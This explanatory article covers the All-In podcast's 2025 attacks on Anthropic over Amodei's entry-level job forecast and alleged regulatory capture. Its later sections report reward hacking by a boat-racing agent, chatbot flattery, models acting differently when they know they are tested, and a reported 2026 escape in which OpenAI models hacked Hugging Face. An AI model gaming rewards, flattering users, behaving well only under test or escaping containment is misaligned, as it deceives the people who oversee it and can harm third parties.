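# The All-In podcast against AI job-loss warnings and Anthropic, 2025

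## The podcast, its hosts and Amodei's forecast of May 2025

All-In is an American podcast about business, technology and politics, hosted by four investors: Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. On 31 May 2025 they took issue with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Amodei had just warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. The hosts thought the warning unfounded and suspected that it served Anthropic's business. Sacks was also President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, and in October 2025 he went further and publicly accused Anthropic of bending regulation to its own advantage.

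The four hosts knew one another from a regular poker game and started the show in March 2020. A typical episode is a long, joking conversation about the news, moderated by Calacanis. A Wall Street Journal profile, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025), cited the research firm Podscribe's figure of about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views per episode, which can count the same person more than once. Who listens probably matters more than the size of the audience, since cabinet secretaries and senators come on as guests, and in July 2025 the show co-hosted the event where the White House unveiled its AI Action Plan (Fortune, 2025).

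Calacanis was an early investor in Uber and Robinhood. Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs the investment company Social Capital. Friedberg worked at Google, sold a company to Monsanto for $1.1 billion and now heads Ohalo, an agriculture technology firm. Sacks was PayPal's first chief operating officer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) described Calacanis as the political outlier, who often criticizes Trump on Iran and inflation but shares the others' view of AI as revolutionary.

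### Sacks's government role and the hosts' investments

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Fortune (2024) called him one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley. Sacks took up the post when the administration began on 20 January 2025, as a special government employee. That status lets outsiders work for the government for up to 130 days in any twelve months while keeping their private careers. Sacks kept co-hosting the podcast and remained a partner at Craft. He announced on 26 March 2026 that his time in the role had ended, as Nandita Bose reported for Reuters, but he continued to advise Trump as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Friedberg sits on the same council.

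Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants them a waiver. Sacks received waivers and also sold some holdings. A White House memo that Axios (2025) reported in June listed Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the stakes he was disposing of. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report from NPR, said that he and Craft still held more than 400 investments in tech firms with ties to AI. The New York Times counted 449 such stakes among 708 tech investments, according to Gizmodo. "Ties to AI" is a loose category, since most software start-ups advertised some AI by 2025, but a few cases are clear, such as Craft's investment in Replit, a start-up whose AI tools write code, which the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) noted in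 a hostile profile.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks answered on All-In that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Both accounts could be factually right, since he gave up direct stakes in some of the biggest AI companies, including a rival of Anthropic, but kept stakes in many smaller ones, which would mostly gain if AI spread quickly under few rules.

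Palihapitiya is chief executive of 8090, which uses AI to engineer software, according to the ITU's *Commissioner — Chamath Palihapitiya*. Social Capital also led a $10 million funding round in 2017 for Groq, a maker of AI chips. In *Groq’s staggering Nvidia deal has strong Canadian connections*, BetaKit expected him to make a significant sum from Groq's later deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. Sayre and Simonetti name no AI company among the holdings of Calacanis or Friedberg. Amodei has a large financial interest too, in Anthropic, and these interests don't show whether either side's arguments are sound.

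### What Amodei forecast

The forecast comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 28 May 2025, which was based on an interview with Amodei in his San Francisco office. Axios reported him as saying that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. This is Axios's paraphrase, so it isn't certain how Amodei phrased the claim or whether he meant the window to cover both the job losses and the unemployment. *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) gave the window as "within five years", which omits the one-year minimum.

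There are two claims here. The first is about workers losing particular jobs to automation, whether or not new jobs appear elsewhere. The second is about unemployment across the whole economy, which depends on where the displaced workers go. If they quickly found new kinds of work, the first claim could be true and the second false.

The second claim is the more drastic. US unemployment was 4.2% in May 2025, in a labor force of roughly 170 million. A rise to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% about 27 million more. The rate reached 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and nearly 15% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. It has not been near 20% since the 1930s.

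Amodei thought high unemployment could coincide with rapid economic growth. Axios quotes him describing a world in which cancer is cured, the budget is balanced, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs", and called this one "very possible scenario" in his mind. (He presumably meant unemployment, since about 40% of American adults had no job in 2025, most of them retired, studying or caring for family.) Predicting that AI will make the economy boom is therefore not enough to refute him, which matters for an objection raised later in the argument. A critic would also have to show that the boom would bring enough jobs soon enough.

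Axios combines Amodei's reasoning with that of other, unnamed AI executives. In outline, they expect AI companies to keep improving their models until the models match or beat people at more and more office tasks. At first people mostly use the models as helpers, which Anthropic's own research found was still the main pattern in 2025. Then companies begin to hand over whole jobs to "agents", AI systems that work on their own, a shift Amodei expected within "as little as a couple of years or less". Employers first stop creating positions, then leave vacancies unfilled, and finally replace existing staff. Young workers would feel the early stages most, because a hiring freeze hurts those who don't yet have a job. Meanwhile, the government says little about these changes, and the public notices them late.

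This mechanism is plausible, but it is thin support for the numbers, since the column contains no model, survey or calculation that yields one half, or 10–20%. Axios added corporate news, such as Microsoft laying off 6,000 people and the security firm CrowdStrike referring to AI when it cut 5% of its staff. But companies lay people off for many reasons, and these cuts are tiny beside the millions in the forecast. The forecast is best read as the judgment of someone who sees the technology early and also sells it. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products, when the company had just released Claude 4. He knew how that looked, and suggested that critics who thought he was hyping his product ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?"

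Amodei's first remedy was to warn people, so that they could rethink their careers and lawmakers could prepare. Anthropic had started a council of economic advisers and an Economic Index, which tracks how different occupations use Claude. Axios took further ideas from its conversations with Anthropic and others: teaching workers to use AI in their present jobs, briefing Congress properly, retraining, and spreading the wealth that AI companies create. Amodei expected "taxes on people like me", perhaps on AI companies in particular, and suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models and redistribute it. He said this was "not in my economic interest".

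Axios wrote that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, raising even one trillion would take about $33 trillion in revenue, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. None of these policies would have limited who may build AI or made it harder for a newcomer to compete with Anthropic, which matters more to the later quarrel over motives than the revenue estimate does.

### The state moratorium

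The interview appeared during a fight in Congress over state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives had passed Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a clause that would have blocked states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounted that the White House backed this moratorium, arguing against different rules in each of the 50 states. The worry had some basis, since state legislators had introduced about 600 AI bills in 2024 and about 100 became law. Unlike large companies, start-ups may not be able to pay lawyers to keep track of all these laws. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer". Supporters of the moratorium also feared that differing state laws would slow American companies in their race with China.

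Opponents replied that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones, so there might be hardly any rules for ten years. Anthropic was among them, and Fortune (2025) described it as "repeatedly opposing" the measure. In a New York Times opinion piece that June, Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national standard requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models and reduce risks.

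On 30 May, two days after the jobs interview, the news site Semafor published *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). It reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, and that this had angered administration staff working on AI. At a recent meeting, officials had complained about the lobbying and about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Another former Biden official, Ben Buchanan, who was advising Anthropic, had opposed Trump's deal to let Gulf states buy advanced AI chips. Amodei's jobs forecast also annoyed the staff.

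All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the account of the meeting comes from only one. Anthropic declined to comment. Albergotti also noted that the company employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. He doubted that its lobbying would make much difference, because the moratorium faced major obstacles anyway. Still, his report shows that the forecast was already one of several grievances before the hosts discussed it on air the next day.

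The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. It would be hard to credit Anthropic with that margin, since Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and parts of Trump's own movement had campaigned against the clause. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had told Axios in May that AI would "eviscerate" entry-level jobs for people under 30, and he became one of Sacks's main opponents on AI policy. Sacks got part of what he wanted in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous.

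### Doomers, existential risk and regulatory capture

A few terms recur on both sides. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good per dollar or hour, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. "Doomer" is the hosts' label for people who warn of severe harm from AI. They use it for people who fear extinction and people who fear job losses, although many have only one of these fears.

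To accuse a firm or industry of regulatory capture is to say that it shapes regulation to serve its own interests rather than the public's, often by burdening competitors. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and benefit from it. Government can do things for a firm that the firm can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline into the market since the board's creation in 1938. An industry with a lot at stake will organize to get such favors, while each member of the public loses only a little and so has little reason to fight back.

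The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding standard for proving regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book he edited with the historian David Moss. An accuser should first say what policy would serve the public, then show that actual policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and then show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that a company favors a rule or would profit from it falls well short of this standard, because companies sometimes profit from good rules.

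To prove the charge against Anthropic, a critic would have to identify a particular law that the company helped bring about, that hurts its rivals more than itself, and that gives the public too little in return. This could plausibly happen, because safety tests and reports cost roughly the same for large and small companies and so burden the small ones most. But frightening forecasts alone would not prove the charge, even if they were exaggerated.

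The standard also applies to companies that want fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets regulation weakened against the public interest. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months for the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Anyone calling this capture would have to meet the same burden of proof.

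## The episode of 31 May 2025: jobs and Anthropic's motives

The hosts discussed AI for about the first 50 minutes of All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. They spent about half of that time on the people behind the warnings and most of the rest on whether AI would destroy jobs. The transcript is machine-generated and garbles some names, so some quoted words may be wrong.

Sacks granted that AI raises legitimate concerns, but objected to a forecast that "50% of white collar jobs are gonna be lost within two years", which he called unknowable and an attempt to grab headlines. Amodei's actual forecast was for half of entry-level white-collar jobs, over one to five years. Later in the episode Sacks gave two more versions, one with 10–20% of knowledge workers losing their jobs and one with 20% of the workforce unemployed in two years. These versions made the forecast easier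 to dismiss. Still, his complaint about false precision also applies to Amodei's own numbers, since Axios gave no calculation behind them.

### Friedberg on returns and hiring

Friedberg made the most general case against the forecast. He said an engineer with AI tools might write 20 or 50 times as much software as before. The same salary would then buy far more software, so the return on hiring would go up. A company that can make 20 times its money instead of twice will invest more, and he expected the extra investment to create "far more jobs" than AI removes.

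Whether this works depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. As a made-up example, suppose productivity in an industry rises by a factor *A* and competition pushes the price down in proportion, to 1/*A* of its old level. Sales then grow by a factor of *A*^*e*. But each worker now makes *A* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of *A*^*e* / *A*, or *A*^(*e*−1). With *A* = 20, the low end of Friedberg's range, an industry that starts with 100 engineers ends up like this:

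| Elasticity *e* | Sales, compared with before | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 times | 22 |
| 1 | 20 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 89 times | 447 |

So the same leap in productivity can eliminate nearly all of an industry's jobs or more than quadruple them. Software might well belong near the bottom of the table. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said the industry thought it had already sold all the servers anyone needed, but customers bought far more once cloud computing made them cheaper to use. Tax returns probably belong near the top, because a household needs one a year however little it costs.

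The example favors Friedberg's argument because every extra unit of output in it still needs some human work. Higher returns do attract more capital, but a company can spend that capital on AI agents and data centers instead of salaries. Calacanis kept raising a version of this problem. He asked Friedberg about drivers and then asked Palihapitiya, who replied, "I'm going to ignore your question." He then went back to Friedberg and pointed out that coders might have more code to write but that nobody would need more driving. Even if cheap robotaxis led people to take more rides, those rides wouldn't create work for drivers.

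Friedberg answered that the change would come faster than the industrial revolution, but so would the benefits. If everything cost half as much, people could keep their standard of living on 30 hours of work a week instead of 60. A latte might fall from $8 to $2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of AI news and takes the risk of extinction seriously, replied that food is now only about 10% of what people spend. Halving its price would be welcome but wouldn't save them much, because they spend mostly on services and on goods in restricted supply. Lower prices are also little help to someone who has lost their whole wage.

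Friedberg's favorite precedent was farming, which he said employed 60% of Americans before the industrial revolution. It supports his view that people eventually find other and often better work. But demand for food is limited, so most farm jobs disappeared as farms became more productive. The move into other work took generations, whereas Amodei was warning of job losses within five years at most.

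### Sacks on growth and bundled tasks

Sacks added an argument he thought he had heard from Nadella. He said that anyone who predicts AI will put 10–20% of knowledge workers out of a job should also be ready to predict economic growth "like we've never seen before", perhaps 10% a year, because AI that powerful would have to produce it.

A firm that used to need 100 people and now makes the same output with 80 has cut a fifth of its jobs and raised output per worker by 25%. If every firm did this at once, a fifth of all workers would lose their jobs and the economy wouldn't have grown. The economy grows when the displaced workers find new work. If they all found equally productive jobs, it would be 25% bigger, which is about 12% a year over two years or 4.6% a year over five, but none of them would still be unemployed. Very fast growth is therefore evidence that displaced workers are finding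 new jobs (or that AI is making much more of everything), and large job losses can happen without it.

The argument is partly right, because the 20 lost wages don't vanish. They go to customers as lower prices or to owners as profits, and some of that money will pay for other people's work. The dispute is over how much of it will, and how soon. Amodei's own scenario already included the boom, so the question wouldn't have shown that he had overlooked it.

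When Nadella spoke to Patel, he dismissed companies that might announce they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, and said "the real benchmark" was the world economy growing at 10%. That passage isn't about layoffs, although Sacks may have had another occasion in mind.

Sacks's better argument was that most jobs are bundles of different tasks. A salesperson talks to prospects, negotiates contracts, helps customers after the sale and passes their complaints to the company. AI can take over some of this, but "to eliminate the whole job is actually very hard". The only exceptions he could think of were drivers and perhaps the most basic customer support. Calacanis gave an example that fits. At a dinner in Singapore, every founder he asked had used AI to write a job description and thought it better than a consultant's, but writing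 job descriptions was perhaps a third or a half of that consultant's job.

This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will disappear quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt that employers will need fewer people. If AI does 30% of the work of ten salespeople, the company needs only seven, unless it wants more selling done. Entry-level jobs may also be less varied than the ones Sacks described, since employers tend to give beginners routine work. Mowshowitz complained that the hosts judged all this by the AI available at the time and didn't account for further progress.

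### New graduates and the Microsoft layoffs

Palihapitiya conceded that companies weren't hiring nearly as many graduates, because existing staff could now do more with AI tools. He considered AI models a glorified autocomplete, and said that "new grads were our autocomplete" before the models came along. He expected "a tough job market for new grads in the established organizations". He based this on his impression as an investor and employer, and offered no figures. Amodei's forecast begins with a similar hiring freeze.

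Palihapitiya advised graduates to master AI tools and then join a young company or start one. His firm, 8090, had about 30 people, mostly young ones who had adopted AI early, with a few senior staff as mentors. Sacks was more hopeful. He thought that graduates' prospects depended mainly on whether the economy was booming, and that coding assistants might help beginners most by making them five or ten times better. But he said, "I don't think we know how this cuts yet", and Palihapitiya agreed. Mowshowitz thought Palihapitiya's advice was sound for an ambitious listener but grim for everyone else, because it gives an advantage only while most graduates don't follow it.

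The sharpest argument was about Microsoft, which had announced about 6,000 layoffs on 13 May while making large profits. Calacanis thought AI was part of the reason. He said managers were losing their jobs because AI could now read a company's messages and code and report who was productive. Sacks called this "total confirmation bias". He objected that Calacanis had just been talking about entry-level staff losing their jobs and had now switched to managers, and said he knew of no AI agent doing a manager's job. Palihapitiya agreed with Sacks.

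Microsoft's own statements mostly support Sacks. O'Brien (2025), in *Microsoft is laying off about 3% of its workforce*, reported that the company gave no specific reason beyond "organizational changes" and said it would focus on having fewer managers. Its finance chief had announced that aim in April. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a spokesperson on the need to "minimize redundancy". But Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft Lays Off 3% of Workers, Focuses on a Leaner Management Tier*, listed software engineering and product management among the roles hit hardest. An AI explanation is more plausible for those roles, since Nadella had said in April that software wrote perhaps 20–30% of the code in some of Microsoft's projects.

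In July, after further job cuts had brought the total to about 15,000 in two months, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told GeekWire that efficiency gains from AI were "not a predominant factor". He acknowledged that rising capital spending had put pressure on other costs, which in the tech industry are mostly people. Microsoft had invested an estimated $80 billion that fiscal year, a record driven by data centers for AI. So some people probably did lose their jobs because of AI, but mainly because Microsoft was paying to build it, which isn't what Calacanis or Amodei meant.

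### Do the warnings follow the fundraising?

Palihapitiya charged that Anthropic's safety warnings "tend to be pretty coincidental with key fundraising moments". As evidence, he said that anyone who asked a chatbot would find the claim "relatively accurate". Meta and Google can pay for AI out of their profits, he said, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to keep finding an angle that brings in investors. He thought the strategy was smart, and he liked the product ("Claude kicks ass").

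Here are four of Anthropic's better-known warnings, each with the next big investment that the company announced:

| Warning | Next investment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Amodei tells a Senate panel that AI may soon help people make bioweapons | Amazon, up to $4 billion, September 2023 | 2 months |
| October 2024: Anthropic urges governments to act on AI within 18 months | Amazon, $4 billion, November 2024 | 3 weeks |
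| February 2025: Amodei says the Paris AI summit neglected the risks | $3.5 billion round, March 2025 | 3 weeks |
| May 2025: Amodei forecasts the loss of entry-level jobs | $13 billion round, September 2025 | 3 months |

Two of the four fit Palihapitiya's theory well. The jobs forecast, which set off the discussion, fits worst because it came about midway between two funding rounds. Its timing matches the launch of Claude 4 much better. Companies start talking to investors well before they announce a round, so even a three-month gap doesn't rule out his theory.

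But a match is easy to find, because the company raises money so often. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* lists rounds in March 2025, September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Any day in that period was within about three months of a fundraising. Anthropic (2026) announced the $65 billion round on 28 May 2026, a year to the day after the jobs interview, presumably by coincidence. None of the hosts did a serious test, which would count all of Anthropic's warnings, including the forgotten ones, and check whether they cluster before investments.

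It's also unclear that the jobs forecast was good for business. It might impress investors by implying that Claude can do a lot of paid work, but it came with Amodei's proposal for a tax on AI companies, and it annoyed White House staff. Mowshowitz thought the forecast too aggressive but was confident that Amodei believed it. He called the fundraising charge plainly false, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had for some time been playing down existential risk in public. Sacks partly agreed that the warnings were sincere. He told Palihapitiya, "I think they believe it all the time," but said that perhaps they timed the press releases.

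### The bioweapons claim

Sacks argued that Anthropic had a pattern of taking a legitimate concern and publicizing its most sensational version. His main example was a warning from "three years ago" that AI could help terrorists make bioweapons. He said he thought Anthropic had shown a sample of what Claude could produce, and that this drew in Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and led to the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said the output had since been "discredited" and "wasn't true".

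Sacks didn't say which output he meant or who had discredited it, so his claim is hard to check. The best-known warning of this kind is Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023. Amodei said that the models of the time could supply some of the missing steps for making a bioweapon, but incompletely and unreliably, and that models two or three years later might be able to supply them all. A bad output from an early model wouldn't refute that forecast about later ones. The testimony also can't have led to the summit, because Sunak had announced it in June. Sacks may have been thinking of something else, but the story as he told it isn't evidence that Anthropic invents dangers. Sacks himself accepted that someone might "one day" use AI to make a bioweapon.

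### The network of donors, officials and Anthropic

Sacks spent longest on what he called a "very tightly wound network" linking effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic. He and Calacanis drew on an article that mapped organizations concerned with existential risk and put their funding at $1.6 billion. Sacks described many of these organizations as fronts that shared the same people, talking points and source of money. That source was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

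Many of the links he listed are real. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Sacks said that Karnofsky "doles out all the money", but this was out of date. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then gone to Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Working at Anthropic is a closer link to the company than the one Sacks described. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined in January 2025 to work on the company's safety policy, and that he had once been Dario Amodei's roommate.

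Sacks also named Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, without mentioning that his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX had since collapsed, and its stake had been sold in 2024 to help repay its customers. It was also true that Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration, though it had hired Republicans as well.

Sacks inferred from these links that the purpose was what he called "global compute governance," meaning national and then international control over the chips and data centers that AI needs. His evidence was that Biden's policies resembled what effective altruists wanted. Biden had issued a long executive order on AI safety, founded the AI Safety Institute and written a "diffusion rule" that required licenses to sell advanced chips in much of the world. Sacks also said that if Trump had not been elected, the government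 would have picked two or three AI companies as winners, and in return they would have built "woke values" into their models.

The first part of this has some truth in it. Many people who fear advanced AI do want governments to track computing power, and Anthropic favored some limits. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes the company's support for "strong and balanced export controls" on chips. But the stated aim of those controls was to keep America ahead, which is very different from world government of AI. Albergotti noted that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a case for building American data centers in many countries when he discussed the sale of chips to Gulf states that May. Clark worried about security because powerful AI would turn these places into factories "that can turn out both cars and tanks".

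Sacks offered no document or witness for the alleged bargain over woke values. His example of a woke model was Google's image generator, which had drawn a Black George Washington, but Google wasn't in the network he described. Mowshowitz answered that Google had made that mistake on its own and that neither Anthropic nor most effective altruists cared about such an agenda. The family ties and job moves could also have arisen because people who share a worry hire, fund and marry each other. They are a fair reason to ask how independent these organizations are of one another, but they can't show that the worry is a pretext.

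Sacks said openly that he wanted Republicans to know where these ideas came from, and that the people behind them needed to be "Loomered", after Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns for the firing of people she considers disloyal to Trump. Because Sacks was a White House adviser, his remark about a company's allies carried more weight than ordinary podcast banter.

### What Sacks conceded, and the replies

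Sacks agreed with the people he was attacking more than his tone suggested. He said there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and that he thought about it "all the time", but he objected that other risks mattered too. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30%, well above his estimate for existential risk, and feared that heavy regulation would let China win. He also doubted that Biden's rules would have prevented the worst outcomes. Friedberg asked who had won the industrial revolution, and considered the idea of an AI race as false as the story about lost jobs.

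Sacks also conceded that if AI caused widespread disruption to jobs, "then obviously the government's gonna have to react", but he said that acting before it happened would be a "total power grab". Mowshowitz agreed that governments could mostly wait to respond to unemployment, and said he knew of no serious proposal to do otherwise. Waiting is a reasonable policy for job losses, which show up in monthly statistics and which governments can partly repair, but it would be a terrible policy for extinction because nobody would be left to react.

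Mowshowitz's most useful criticism was that the hosts merged fears of job loss and extinction under the word "doomer". Sacks presented bioweapons, superintelligence and job loss as successive scares from a single campaign. Mowshowitz replied that the people who worry about jobs and the people who worry about extinction are mostly different, and that job losses are an ordinary problem with ordinary remedies. Amodei does voice both fears, which makes them easy to confuse in his case, but many people who worry about their children's first jobs have never heard of effective altruism.

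Mowshowitz also treated the four hosts as a single "they", working from a transcript that mostly didn't identify the speakers. For example, he accused them of claiming both that AI was behind layoffs and that it wasn't, when Calacanis and Sacks were disagreeing with each other. He also called many of their claims lies, which requires knowing what the hosts believed, but elsewhere he allowed that they might just be confused.

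Amodei responded to the label on 30 July 2025, on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said. As Lichtenberg recounted, Amodei's father had died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time, and three or four years later the cure rate was roughly 95%. Amodei said this had taught him how urgent such problems are, and that he saw AI as the way to solve the ones in biology that are beyond human scale. He thought he appreciated AI's benefits better than many self-described optimists did, and he called some doomers' argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

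Amodei was angriest about the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. He attributed this view to people like Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". The story of his father makes it harder to believe that he wants to stop AI, but it has no bearing on whether half of entry-level jobs will disappear or whom the rules he favors would help. Nvidia replied by accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", that is, against AI models that anyone can download and adapt.

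## October 2025: Clark's essay, Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Four days later, in the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, Sacks described the law as part of a "regulatory frenzy" in the states. He said that legislators in all 50 states had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year and that 118 AI laws had passed.

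Calacanis thought the new law meant that "you gotta go to the government to release a new model", and compared it to an app store approving updates. He was wrong, and the other hosts didn't correct him. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has to publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new model. No official has to approve the model or read the report.

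Sacks described the law more accurately. He said it was less intrusive than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that if reporting on safety risks were all it required, "it wouldn't be so bad". But he again worried about 50 different sets of state rules, which he called "a trap for startups". He also called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent", because Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, and his allies had 17 more AI bills waiting.

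Sacks cited a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of where this would lead. He said a lender could break the law by using an AI model that never considered race, if its decisions still hurt one racial group more than others, and that the model's developer could be liable too. He thought developers could comply only by adding a "DEI layer" that made their models less truthful.

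Friedberg preferred laws that punish people for causing harm, and thought existing ones covered most of the harm AI might do. Calacanis was torn, since he credited California's strict car standards with clearing the smog over Los Angeles. He ended by challenging listeners to name a harm AI could do that existing laws didn't cover. A good candidate came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Hacking is a crime, but the law mainly punishes people who do it knowingly, and presumably nobody at OpenAI meant this to happen. Even SB 53 might not have required a report, because it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt or killed.

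### What Clark wrote

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, gave a talk that autumn at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and sees a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said his argument didn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He was afraid because developers grow these systems more than they design them, and can't fully explain or predict what they do.

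One of Clark's reasons for his fear was that Anthropic had found more signs of "situational awareness" in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI model. This matters for safety because a model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during the test.

Another of Clark's reasons dated from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI and wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to get a high score. Instead of finishing the race, the agent kept scoring by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same target, crashing into walls and catching fire as it went. The designers had wanted a good racer but had rewarded points, and Clark thought that training a language model to be "helpful" carries the same risk. He gave the example of a friend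 who has manic episodes and announces plans to move to Antarctica. A chatbot might reply "you're absolutely right!", whereas Clark tells the friend to sleep on it.

He also saw an early path to AI systems designing their successors. AI systems already wrote "non-trivial chunks of code" for the tools that would train future systems, though he said this wasn't yet self-improving AI. The boat is good evidence that AI can pursue the wrong goal, but it doesn't show how dangerous that will be in more capable systems, and none of this evidence fully supports the metaphor of a "creature".

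Clark's requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen more to labor groups, religious leaders and the general public, and the public to demand information from the companies. For example, he said people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people anxious about misaligned AI should force companies to publish details about it. He didn't propose licenses or any limit on who may build AI.

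Clark wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that "we" should have policy ideas ready for it. It is more natural to read this as a case for modest rules now, so that a frightened public doesn't get drastic ones later, but someone who already distrusts Anthropic could see it as a plan to profit from fear.

### The exchange, 14–21 October

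Sacks quoted the essay on X on 14 October and wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported on the post for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

In a polite reply, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*, Clark said Anthropic had learned from its start-up customers that simple rules would help the whole industry, especially with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, said the federal government was best placed to require it, and offered to work with Sacks. He warned that without such rules AI might get reactive, restrictive regulation, as nuclear power did. According to The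 Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas.

On 15 October the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the company was in trouble for its views. Sacks replied that "nothing could be further from the truth", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. The GSA (2025), the government's purchasing agency, had announced a deal in August under which Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1. Sacks also said that Anthropic had chosen to position itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". Axios' *Anthropic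 tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) also quoted his reply.

That deal didn't last. In March 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the GSA removed the company from its government-wide contracts (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, which forced the company to disable it for all users for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). Neither episode proves that Sacks was targeting Anthropic in October 2025, but both show that the company has not captured the federal government.

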